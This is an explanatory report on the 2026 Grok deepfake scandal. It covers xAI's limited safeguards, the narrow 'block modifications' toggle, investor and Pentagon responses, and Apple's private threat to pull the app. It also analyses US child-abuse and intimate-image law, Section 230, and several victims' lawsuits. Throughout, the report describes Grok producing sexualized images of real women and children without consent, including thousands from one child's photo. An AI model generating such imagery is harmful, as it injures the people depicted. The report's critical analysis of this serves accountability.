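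xAI may have trained or instructed its filters mainly on the abuse that had made the news, most of which targeted women. A rule against undressing people without their consent has no reason to treat men differently, so the result suggests that xAI was blocking a familiar kind of picture instead of enforcing the general rule it had announced.

The difference also affects how to read the Reuters figures, because two thirds of the reporters were men and The Independent does not separate the results by sex. If Grok was already stricter about women in January, its compliance rate for photos of women would have been lower than 82 percent. The rate was still above zero, because Grok agreed to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini after the reporter said they had not asked her permission.

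### The setting that blocks tagged edits

Social Media Today first reported that in March X added a switch that appears while a user is uploading an image or video. X labeled it "block modifications by Grok", but in the small print underneath, X promised only to stop the @Grok account from changing the picture.

Weatherbed (2026), in *X grok xai edit blocker photo toggle*, found a switch in X's iPhone app for blocking Grok's edits to a photo, and wrote that it was nowhere close to solving the problem. The Verge's tests found that the switch only stopped people from tagging Grok under the photo with editing instructions. By then only subscribers could make edits that way, so most users were already unable to use the method it blocked. Shrivastava (2026), in *X lets some users limit modification to their images with Grok AI*, likewise described the switch as blocking only certain editing methods.

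The label "block modifications by Grok" could also give people a false sense of safety. A woman who turned the setting on might reasonably post a photo that she would otherwise have kept to herself. The switch was part of the upload process, so it helped only people who knew about it before they posted. Blocking edits by default unless the poster allowed them would have protected everyone else too.

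### Grok Imagine goes behind a subscription

Around March 20, free users began complaining that they could no longer use Grok Imagine. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, collected their posts and asked whether the cause was a technical fault or a plan to sell more subscriptions. According to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026), an xAI employee confirmed on X that only paying users could use the tool "in the near term", and the stated reason was user growth.

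The Privacy Commissioner of Canada confirms this more firmly but gives no date. xAI told the regulator that it had banned free users from generating images and videos in the Imagine tab of its website and app. It said it had also limited how much they could generate in the Chat tab, so some free access remained. xAI presented these restrictions as part of its measures against abusive images. Safety may have been one reason for them, but they also save computing power and bring in subscriptions, so they are weak evidence of a new commitment to safety.

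The table lists the rules for each route. The edit image button is grouped with the website because clicking it takes the user to grok.com.

| Route | January 9 | January 14 | Late March |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok replies | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with no revealing edits of real people | Same, and people can block tagged edits of photos they upload |
| Grok chat inside X | Free | Free, with revealing images of real people blocked in some countries | No confirmed change |
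| Grok's website and app | Free | Free, and X's announcement did not mention them | Imagine tab for subscribers only, some free images in the Chat tab |

### What was still online in June

By June, xAI had told the Canadian commissioner about further changes. It said it had become better at recognizing and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and at detecting images of minors. It also said it was searching social media for content that broke its rules and testing a system that would consider the context of a request.

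Wired's reporters then went through hundreds of public grok.com links and found that the site was still hosting dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, made without their consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some were obviously artificial and others were photorealistic. The women included a member of the US Congress. One video shared on X showed Ashley St. Clair, who had been suing xAI since January, dancing in a bikini.

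Neither company answered Wired's questions, but the material soon disappeared from grok.com, and X took down the posts that linked to it. A few reporters had found these files by checking public links, so xAI could have found them too. It had told the Canadian regulator that it was already looking for such content.

The findings are less clear on whether Grok was still making such pictures. The site hides each item's creation date, so some may predate the January restrictions. Others had appeared on X only days earlier. Grok keeps creations private by default, so the public links were probably a small part of the total.

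Researchers told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. Their complaints are useful evidence because these users were still trying to make the images and finding it harder.

Grok remained more permissive than most of its competitors. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the problematic prompts when Wired tried them, while Gemini rejected one but produced an image for another. Henry Ajder, who has studied explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, said the companies had made some changes but had still not brought Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools.

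Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reached a similar view. He said the number of images had fallen but they were still available on the platform, according to FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). In his report, he found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. xAI had given him no measurements for the website and app. The companies have since promised him quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards perform.

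### Whether X's announcement was misleading

Virginia alleges that X's January statements about blocking revealing edits were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because people could still make the images on Grok's app and website. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations, so they should not be counted as separate confirmation of what the reporters found.

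X has a reasonable defense if a court reads its words literally. Its worldwide rule covered only the @Grok account, and sexualized images in that account's replies had become much rarer by then. Officials in the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok after the changes. But few readers would have noticed how narrow the wording was. The morning after the announcement, Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI was stopping people from using Grok to make such images. The free app was still making them at the time.

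## Investors, the Pentagon and the app stores during the scandal

On January 6, 2026, while @Grok was posting thousands of sexualized images an hour, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, put the company's expected valuation at $230 billion and noted that Fortune had published on the same day Ashley St. Clair's account of Grok undressing her.

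In its announcement, xAI (2026) named Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Baron Capital among the investors. Nvidia and Cisco joined as strategic investors. xAI promoted Grok Imagine's editing abilities in the same post but did not mention the pictures people were making with them. When a news agency asked about the funding, xAI replied with its usual "Legacy Media Lies", according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (2026).

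The Atlantic asked many of X's investors whether they endorsed the use of X and Grok to make and spread nonconsensual sexual images. They included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and the state investment firms of Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None of them answered, according to *Live Coverage* (Dupré, 2026). The magazine also asked Fidelity, which had just invested in xAI's January round.

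The investors' silence doesn't show that they approved. The funding round is also weak evidence that they considered the scandal and decided it didn't matter. A deal of this size usually takes weeks or months to negotiate, and the pictures became international news only a few days before the announcement, so most of the money was probably committed by then. But the warnings about spicy mode had been public since August, and an investor who looked into the company's products could have found them easily.

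Some of the investors also had other business with xAI. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. In October 2025 Valor agreed to lease AI hardware to an xAI subsidiary. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its prospectus, lists the deal as about $4.5 billion of debt. Nvidia makes the chips that xAI was buying in huge numbers. Valor and Nvidia both had reasons unrelated to Grok's images to want xAI to keep growing.

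### The Pentagon goes ahead

On December 22, 2025, before the surge in images, the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok models to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. On January 12, with the scandal in the news worldwide, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the plan in a speech at SpaceX's site in South Texas, saying that Grok would join Google's model on the department's networks later that month. Hegseth wanted leading AI models on both unclassified and classified networks, and rejected models that would not help the military fight wars.

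Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts objected in a March letter to Hegseth. She cited sexual images of children among Grok's failures and argued that its weak safeguards could endanger military personnel and classified systems.

The Pentagon could have backed out, since SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that the US government can end contracts "at its convenience". It lists AI among the products it sells to agencies including the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth's reasons were about military usefulness, and a chatbot that makes sexualized images of strangers on X may still summarize a logistics report well. Warren worried that a company that released one product without adequate safeguards may have done the same with others, which is a reasonable concern about any supplier to a classified network.

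### The campaign to remove X and Grok from the app stores

On January 9, three Democratic senators published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with its violations of store policy, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). The senators were Ron Wyden of Oregon, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Edward Markey of Massachusetts.

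Apple prohibits "overly sexual or pornographic material" and reserves the right to remove apps that are "just plain creepy", according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Google can remove an app that fails to prohibit users from "creating, uploading, or distributing content that facilitates the exploitation or abuse of children", according to Briefly's *Democrats ask Apple and Google to remove X's undressing bot*. X and xAI prohibited such content on paper, so Google would have had to look at what the apps produced to enforce this rule.

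The senators also accused Apple and Google of inconsistency. According to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, even though using those apps was lawful. Both companies had also defended their control over app distribution, in court and in public, by arguing that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. The senators wrote that leaving Grok in the stores would undermine that claim.

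As the immigration apps showed, the stores can act fast, but removing X would have affected far more people, most of whom used it for ordinary posts. Removing only the Grok app would have been easier to justify. Neither step would have shut down Grok's website or deleted the apps from phones that already had them. Removal would mainly have cut xAI off from new users and prevented it from updating its apps.

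On January 15 a campaign called Get Grok Gone delivered its own letters to Apple and Google. It argued that xAI's new restrictions were inadequate, and accused both companies of profiting from nonconsensual imagery and child abuse material that their policies banned. The app stores usually take a share of subscriptions sold inside apps, so they stood to earn money when X put @Grok's images behind a paywall.

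### What Apple and Google did

Apple said almost nothing in public. In April, NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators, which showed that the company had acted in January. Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Apple privately warned xAI it would remove the Grok app unless the company stopped the sexualized deepfakes. Apple rejected an updated app from xAI as inadequate and asked for further changes. It approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

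Apple is the only business with power over xAI that is known to have used it. Its threat may help explain why xAI kept adding restrictions in January, though regulators in several countries were also pressing the company at the time. Grok still complied with most of Reuters' test prompts at the end of January, but Apple kept the app in its store.

Apple's store rated Grok for ages 13 and up, but Apple kept secret its finding that the app had broken the store's rules. Parents deciding whether to let a teenager install it had no way of knowing. A public warning would have told them, and would probably have put more pressure on xAI.

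Much less is known about what Google did. According to iDrop News, neither Apple nor Google published a reply to the senators. The letter NBC News obtained was Apple's. Google may have pressed xAI in private or done nothing.

The campaign later widened to other apps. On May 19, a coalition of 55 US groups led by UltraViolet Action asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google for offering dozens of nudify apps, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that joined the coalition. EPIC called Grok the most infamous example.

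### Did more people use X and Grok?

Use of Grok to make images certainly rose, since outside counts show @Grok's output growing about fourteenfold at the turn of the year.

The evidence that X and Grok as a whole gained users comes from Musk's companies. X's head of product reported record engagement on January 6. In its prospectus, SpaceX gave these monthly figures for the end of each quarter:

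| | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of X and Grok combined | 520 million | 550 million | up 6 percent |
| Users of Grok's AI features | 89 million | 117 million | up 31 percent |

An increase of 31 percent in three months is large, but it's hard to say how much of it the scandal caused. The trend had already begun by the first date, and by the second, xAI had restricted the tool several times and put most image generation behind a subscription. Neither figure would include people who came out of curiosity in January and left in February. Grok was also gaining users for ordinary reasons, as other chatbots were.

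The companies' figures also disagree at times. In its January funding announcement, xAI claimed about 600 million monthly users across X and the Grok apps, 15 percent more than SpaceX later reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the end of December. The companies may have counted differently, but SpaceX faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus, so its number deserves more trust. According to Sacra, an investment-research site, X claimed in February that people had downloaded its app 120 million times in the previous month. Combined monthly users of X and Grok grew by only 30 million over the whole quarter, so most of those downloads can't have added a lasting user.

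### Was the scandal good for business?

Funding and government contracts went ahead during the scandal. The published accounts don't establish whether the scandal itself made money for Musk's companies, as some people conclude, or whether someone stoked it to increase the companies' value, a suspicion French prosecutors have raised.

Subscription revenue is the best evidence that Grok's image tools brought in money. Revenue from subscriptions to X and Grok rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). It had risen by $365 million in all of 2025, or about $91 million a quarter. Growth roughly doubled in the quarter when X and xAI began charging for image tools that had been free. Some of the new subscribers may have wanted to undress people in images, but others will have wanted the ordinary image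 tools or a better chatbot, and SpaceX did not break the figure down.

Ad sales, by contrast, fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX attributed the drop to an overhaul of its advertising tools. That may be true, but many brands would also rather not appear on a site full of sexualized pictures of women who didn't consent to them.

Both changes are small compared with the losses of SpaceX's AI division, which includes X. The division had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025, or about $1.6 billion a quarter. If all the extra subscription revenue had come from the scandal, it would have covered about a ninth of the average quarterly loss.

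The division's revenue then jumped to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, but SiliconANGLE reports that $1.6 billion of this came from newly signed cloud contracts, under which other companies pay to use SpaceX's computers. The remaining $960 million was about 30 percent more than the whole division's revenue a year earlier. X and Grok kept growing despite the scandal, though we don't know whether they would have grown faster without it.

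SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, went public on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The AI division brought in only about 17 percent of the company's revenue in 2025, so buyers of the shares may have cared mostly about satellites and rockets. Four days after the listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI, including that its co-founders had left.

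### The legal risk in SpaceX's prospectus

In the prospectus it filed on May 20, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", Wired reports, and that it could lose access to some markets because of misuse of its AI, as had already happened. PC Gamer quotes a further warning that such features could limit SpaceX's ability to distribute its products "through certain partners". SpaceX did not name the partners, but the app stores are obvious candidates. Musk had been less cautious in March, when he was still saying that anything allowed in an R-rated movie was allowed in Grok Imagine.

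MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out that US law requires companies to list such risks, and that listing them helps protect a company from later lawsuits. The warnings are therefore not a prediction that these risks will come true.

SpaceX also disclosed that, by December 31, 2025, it had set aside $530 million for probable losses in all its litigation. Wired wrote that some of the money could be for complaints about Grok's images. The French technology site Clubic, in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), wrote that SpaceX had put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than 460 million euros. Clubic appears to have converted the full $530 million to euros and attributed all of it to Grok.

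Any part of the $530 million that covers the lawsuits over Grok's images may be very small. A company sets money aside for a lawsuit when it thinks a loss is probable and can estimate the amount. SpaceX gave no estimate for the image lawsuits and said that, unless it specified otherwise, it could not reasonably estimate possible losses in the cases it described. It also said it would defend itself vigorously. The first image lawsuit it names dates from January 23, more than three weeks after the date of the $530 million figure. Accounting rules can allow a company to count a later lawsuit over earlier events, so the dates alone don't rule out that the figure includes money for the image lawsuits.

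Other disputes could account for much of the $530 million SpaceX set aside. A patent owner had won $172 million from Twitter, including interest, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros over its blue checkmarks, advertising records and treatment of researchers. If SpaceX set aside the full amount for both, they make up about $310 million of the total, or nearly three fifths, at the exchange rate implied by Clubic's conversion.

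By August SpaceX had reduced its company-wide reserve to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The disputes SpaceX faced included privacy and patent cases as well as the Grok deepfakes, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026). A reserve can shrink because a company pays a claim or because it expects to lose less, so the drop does not show that the image lawsuits had become less dangerous to SpaceX.

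## US child abuse and intimate-image law, and the victims' lawsuits

Federal law protects the children in Grok's pictures much more strongly than the adults. Sexualizing a photo of a real child may be a serious crime even if nobody else sees the result. Publishing an image altered to make an adult appear nude can also be a crime, but putting an adult in an ordinary bikini probably breaks no federal law on intimate images. Victims who sue xAI also have to overcome Section 230, which usually protects websites from claims over what their users post.

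### Altered photos of real children

Federal law bans pictures of a minor (anyone under 18) engaged in "sexually explicit conduct", and still calls such pictures child pornography. The definition includes a picture "created, adapted, or modified" so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaged in such conduct, even if the child did nothing sexual. The child must be recognizable as a real person, by face or some other distinctive feature. The person may since have grown up, so the law can cover edits of the photo of Ashley St. Clair at 14. Possession alone can bring up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the child is under 12.

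Congress passed the rule on altered photos in 1996, together with a ban on pictures that merely appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that nobody abuses a child to make pictures of invented children. The Court did not rule on altered photos of real children, because nobody in the case had challenged that rule, but it noted that such photos affect real children's interests.

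Several appeals courts have since upheld the rule on altered photos. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer had altered innocent photos of two girls to show them in sex acts. The Sixth Circuit upheld damages of $150,000 for each girl, even though the lawyer had made the pictures as courtroom exhibits to help defend people accused of child pornography offenses. After *Ashcroft*, Congress also banned generated pictures that are indistinguishable from a real minor, and obscene pictures of minors, including drawings. Prosecutors can try these laws when Grok invents the child, but they face more constitutional objections or have to prove obscenity, so a case is much simpler when the picture started as a photo of a real child.

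The picture must also show sexually explicit conduct. This means a real or simulated sex act, or a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, pubic area or anus. Nudity alone isn't enough, which is why parents can photograph a toddler in the bath. Many courts use six factors from *United States v. Dost* (1986), a decision by a federal court in California:

- whether the picture focuses on the genital area
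- whether the setting is sexually suggestive
- whether the pose or clothing is inappropriate for the child's age
- how much the child is wearing
- whether the child appears sexually coy or willing
- whether the picture is meant to arouse the viewer

A picture need not meet all six *Dost* factors, and the child may be clothed. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), the Third Circuit upheld a conviction over videos that zoomed in on girls' clothed genital areas. But the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the *Dost* factors in 2022 and adopted a narrower test. An edit that only changes a child's clothes into an ordinary swimsuit would therefore probably not meet the legal definition, but one that also adds a sexual pose and transparent clothing might.

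All these crimes require knowledge. A user who asks for such a picture knows what they asked for, but xAI's systems generate pictures automatically, with no employee looking at them. A prosecutor would probably have to prove not just that the company's safeguards were poor, but that people there knew it was producing or distributing illegal pictures. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, counted a handful of federal prosecutions over AI-altered images of real children and several dozen state ones. She called the companies' own liability "uncharted territory", according to *Grok is undressing children*.

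### The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers both authentic pictures and AI forgeries, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains, but only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photo. A picture is intimate if it shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, the nipples of a woman or an older girl, sexual fluids on the person's body, or sexually explicit conduct.

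An image of an adult in an opaque bikini fits none of these categories, even if she finds it humiliating. Transparent clothing is a harder case because lawyers can argue about whether a body part visible through fabric is "uncovered".

A realistic nude edit of an adult clearly qualifies. Publishing it is a crime if she did not consent, she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially, the picture is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor. For a picture of a minor, the prosecutor must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The Act can cover a nude picture of a child that isn't lascivious enough to count as child pornography. It punishes only publishing and threats to publish, so it doesn't cover a user who makes nude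 edits of an adult on grok.com and keeps them.

xAI's own account published the pictures in the @Grok replies, which raises the question of whether the company itself could be prosecuted. The criminal part of the Act applies to "any person", which in federal law usually includes companies, although Ms. Magazine writes that it covers only individuals who post such images and not the platforms that distribute them. The main obstacle to prosecuting xAI would again be proving that it acted knowingly. The user who tagged Grok didn't personally post the picture, but a prosecutor could try using the federal law that punishes people who cause someone else to commit a criminal act.

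The Act also gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. A site that mainly hosts users' content now has 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, and must try to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. They took effect more than four months after the surge, too late for the women who reported posts to X in January. They use the same definition of an intimate image, so the Act doesn't require X to remove an ordinary bikini edit. X is clearly covered, but it's less certain that grok.com counts as a site that mainly hosts users' content.

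The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue over forged intimate images by extending a 2022 law that already covers authentic ones. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, Bloomberg Government reports, which is the latest step confirmed. To become law, it also needs the House's approval and the president's signature. The American Inns of Court's *Unmoderated and Unhinged* describes the bill as making platforms that host the images liable too, but it doesn't repeal Section 230, so platforms would still have a defense.

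| Example | Child pornography statutes | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in an opaque bikini | Not covered | Not covered | No right to sue |
| Realistic nude edit of an adult | Not covered | Publishing can be a crime, and platforms must remove it on request | Victim could sue people who made or shared it |
| Sexualized edit of a real child | Even possession is a crime if it shows a sex act or lascivious exhibition | Publishing can be a crime, and platforms must remove it on request, if it is nude or explicit | Victim could sue if it is nude or explicit |

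### Does Section 230 protect xAI?

Victims can also sue under state law, for example over a defective product or an invasion of privacy, and those claims don't always require nudity. Internet companies have defeated many such suits with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 doesn't protect against federal criminal charges.

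Section 230 usually protects X when a user uploads an abusive picture to the site, because the user provided it. If Grok generated the picture, the courts have to decide who provided it. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider under the statute, so the user and xAI could both qualify.

St. Clair's lawyers argue that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, likewise told Gizmodo that the law does not protect AI chatbots for content they generate. Courts aren't bound by what a legislator says decades after a law passes, but a federal court in California also found a limit to Section 230 in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had clicked on fraudulent Facebook and Instagram ads alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the ads' text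 and images. The court held that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the plaintiffs lost anyway.

xAI can reply that Grok is only a tool. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, has protected sites that give users "content-neutral tools", as Lawfare notes in discussing *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*. In an earlier case, the same court said that a site loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. On this argument, the user contributes the unlawful part by choosing the woman and asking for the bikini, and Grok would have put her in a coat just as readily.

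*Bouck* may also do xAI less harm than it first appears. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the ruling unprecedented and emphasize that it concerned text and images that Meta's software chose without an explicit request from the advertiser. Many of Grok's users explicitly asked for the images they got. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The comparison with Grok is weak, though, because moderation software decides what to do with other people's posts and does not make new pictures.

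The plaintiffs have the better argument. xAI's model creates the body that makes the picture abusive, which seems enough to make xAI at least partly responsible. X has a stronger defense when a user downloads a picture from grok.com and posts it on X, because X is then only hosting it. The known rulings in the Grok cases haven't settled the question, since they mostly concern which court should hear each case and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous.

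### St. Clair's suit

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked or in other sexual situations, and that xAI failed to remove the pictures after she asked publicly and privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She calls Grok a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed". Lawyers have made similar product claims against social media companies so they can argue that the harm came from the product's design rather than from someone else's post.

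The case moved to federal court almost immediately. On the day she sued, xAI filed its own suit against her in Texas, saying she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. X has had a similar rule since 2024, which sends federal lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas, although the company's headquarters is outside that district. Fortune (2026) reports that Republican presidents appointed 10 of the district's 11 active judges. It also reports that the district assigns cases based on where in the district a party files, while most federal courts assign them at random. xAI's suit went to Judge Reed O'Connor, who has owned Tesla stock and has at least once withdrawn from a case after his holdings drew scrutiny.

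In January the New York judge refused to issue an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why he shouldn't grant one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). He also asked why the case shouldn't move to Texas, and the court later decided to transfer it. Mealey's reports that St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, but that in July the judge declined to delay the move, finding she hadn't shown she was likely to succeed.

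St. Clair had called xAI's Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the court there to dismiss it, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair*. In August xAI asked the court not to dismiss it. More than half a year into the litigation, the two sides were still arguing over where she should have sued.

### The class action of January 23

Eight days after St. Clair's lawsuit, a South Carolina woman sued xAI in federal court in California on behalf of everyone Grok had sexualized without consent. She had posted a photo of herself fully clothed on January 2 and woke up to find that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The picture stayed up for three days. She missed work while trying to get it removed and worried that her employer would see it.

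Her picture was a bikini edit, so this suit is an important test for the many victims the Take It Down Act doesn't cover. Her claims include defective design, negligence, defamation, intrusion into private affairs and unauthorized use of her likeness. None of them depends on how much skin the picture shows, although a jury would probably award more for a more explicit picture.

Three more plaintiffs have joined, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A woman from Ohio says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days. A man from New Jersey found two altered versions of a shirtless photo he had posted. Another woman from South Carolina alleges that her father, whom police arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material, used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. The altered pictures did not appear on X.

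xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. It argued that the three plaintiffs who used X had accepted the Texas rule by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. They added that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later changes. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that courts are inconsistent about such updates and that the details of the screen "matter a ton".

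The plaintiffs have won the main procedural disputes so far. On July 30 the judge let them keep their names secret, finding that their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September he refused to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). He has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent a class, which could be difficult for them because Grok's pictures and the requests that produced them varied so much.

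### The Tennessee case and the 7,000 images

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI on March 16, alleging that someone turned their ordinary photos, some from a school yearbook or homecoming, into explicit images and videos, then traded them online for sexual pictures of other children. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that one of them received a link to a server on Discord, a chat platform, with images of at least 18 other girls, many of whom she recognized from school. Police have arrested the man the teenagers accuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has entered the teenagers' files in a database, so they will get a notice whenever their images turn up in a criminal case.

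The teenagers alleged that he used another company's app, which had licensed xAI's technology, rather than Grok's own app. In July their lawyers added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, and alleged that the app on his phone relied on Stability's tools. An app can use more than one model, so the two allegations don't necessarily conflict. But the teenagers will need to prove which model made their pictures, and naming a second company gives xAI an obvious way to contest its role. Stability AI told NPR that it had "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

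Two new plaintiffs have a more direct claim against xAI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photo of her at about age 11. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say the photo showed her asleep on a couch in a panda pajama shirt. Her lawyer said investigators told her that the stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive than other models. He died by suicide two days after police searched his devices and charged him. An adult relative of a classmate took the picture of Jane Doe 5 from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14.

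If the allegation about the stepfather is true, xAI's filters failed many times, not just on one clever request. A system that flagged accounts for repeated suspicious requests should have flagged his long before he reached thousands of images.

The plaintiffs rely partly on Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography crimes collect $150,000 each without proving how much they lost. A thousand successful class members would therefore cost xAI $150 million. Each would still have to show an underlying crime, and the lawyers have narrowed their description of the class accordingly. In March it covered "sexualized" pictures made from photos of minors, but in July it covered only "sexually explicit" ones.

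The plaintiffs also sue under a federal trafficking law. One advantage of this law is that Congress exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018, but the exemption is narrow. In a case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit required plaintiffs to show that the site itself had knowingly participated in trafficking, so evidence that xAI merely profited from a carelessly designed product probably wouldn't be enough.

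Other families have sued separately. On August 14 the Potts Law Firm (2026) announced its fourth suit against xAI, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy. He is the firm's first male client in these cases.

### What xAI had to report

A US company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, but it has no duty to search for such material. A large company that knowingly fails to report faces fines of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The law lets the company decide most of what a report contains, including whether to attach the images or the user's IP address, which helps police trace an internet connection.

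According to Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs allege that by early 2026 the National Center had found 90 percent of xAI's reports useless to police because xAI left out information about the users. Oregon's complaint gives figures that work out to the same share, and both may draw on the same data. xAI conceded part of this in Fernández's April letter to Senator Grassley.

Jane Doe 4's account is harder to reconcile with the rest of his letter. Fernández wrote that every report in 2026 had included the added information. Jane Doe 4 alleges that xAI sent only one tip about her, in February, after her stepfather asked for a picture of several men raping her. She says the tip included the original photo but none of the generated ones, and no IP address. She also alleges that investigators repeatedly asked for the address and that xAI's silence delayed them for weeks. Either her allegation is wrong,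 or the added information did not include what police needed most, or Fernández's assurance was inaccurate.

Even if the 90 percent figure is right, xAI may not have broken the reporting law. The center wrote in March that many companies send reports without enough information to act on, because the law does not require them to include it. Plaintiffs could still use poor reports as evidence of negligence. Section 230 may be less of an obstacle to that claim. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed most of two boys' claims over an abuse video but let them sue over the company's alleged failure to report it promptly.

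In July xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent the center 73,604 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but the ratio is a poor measure of the reports' quality because several reports may concern one person, many users live abroad, and investigations take time. The arrests do show that some of the reports were useful.

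### The allegation about training data

On August 26 a survivor of child sexual abuse filed a proposed class action in San José that goes further than the other suits. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok produced new abuse images of her. She also says xAI used Grok's output for further training, which could create a cycle, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). She is asking the court to order xAI to destroy all such material it generated.

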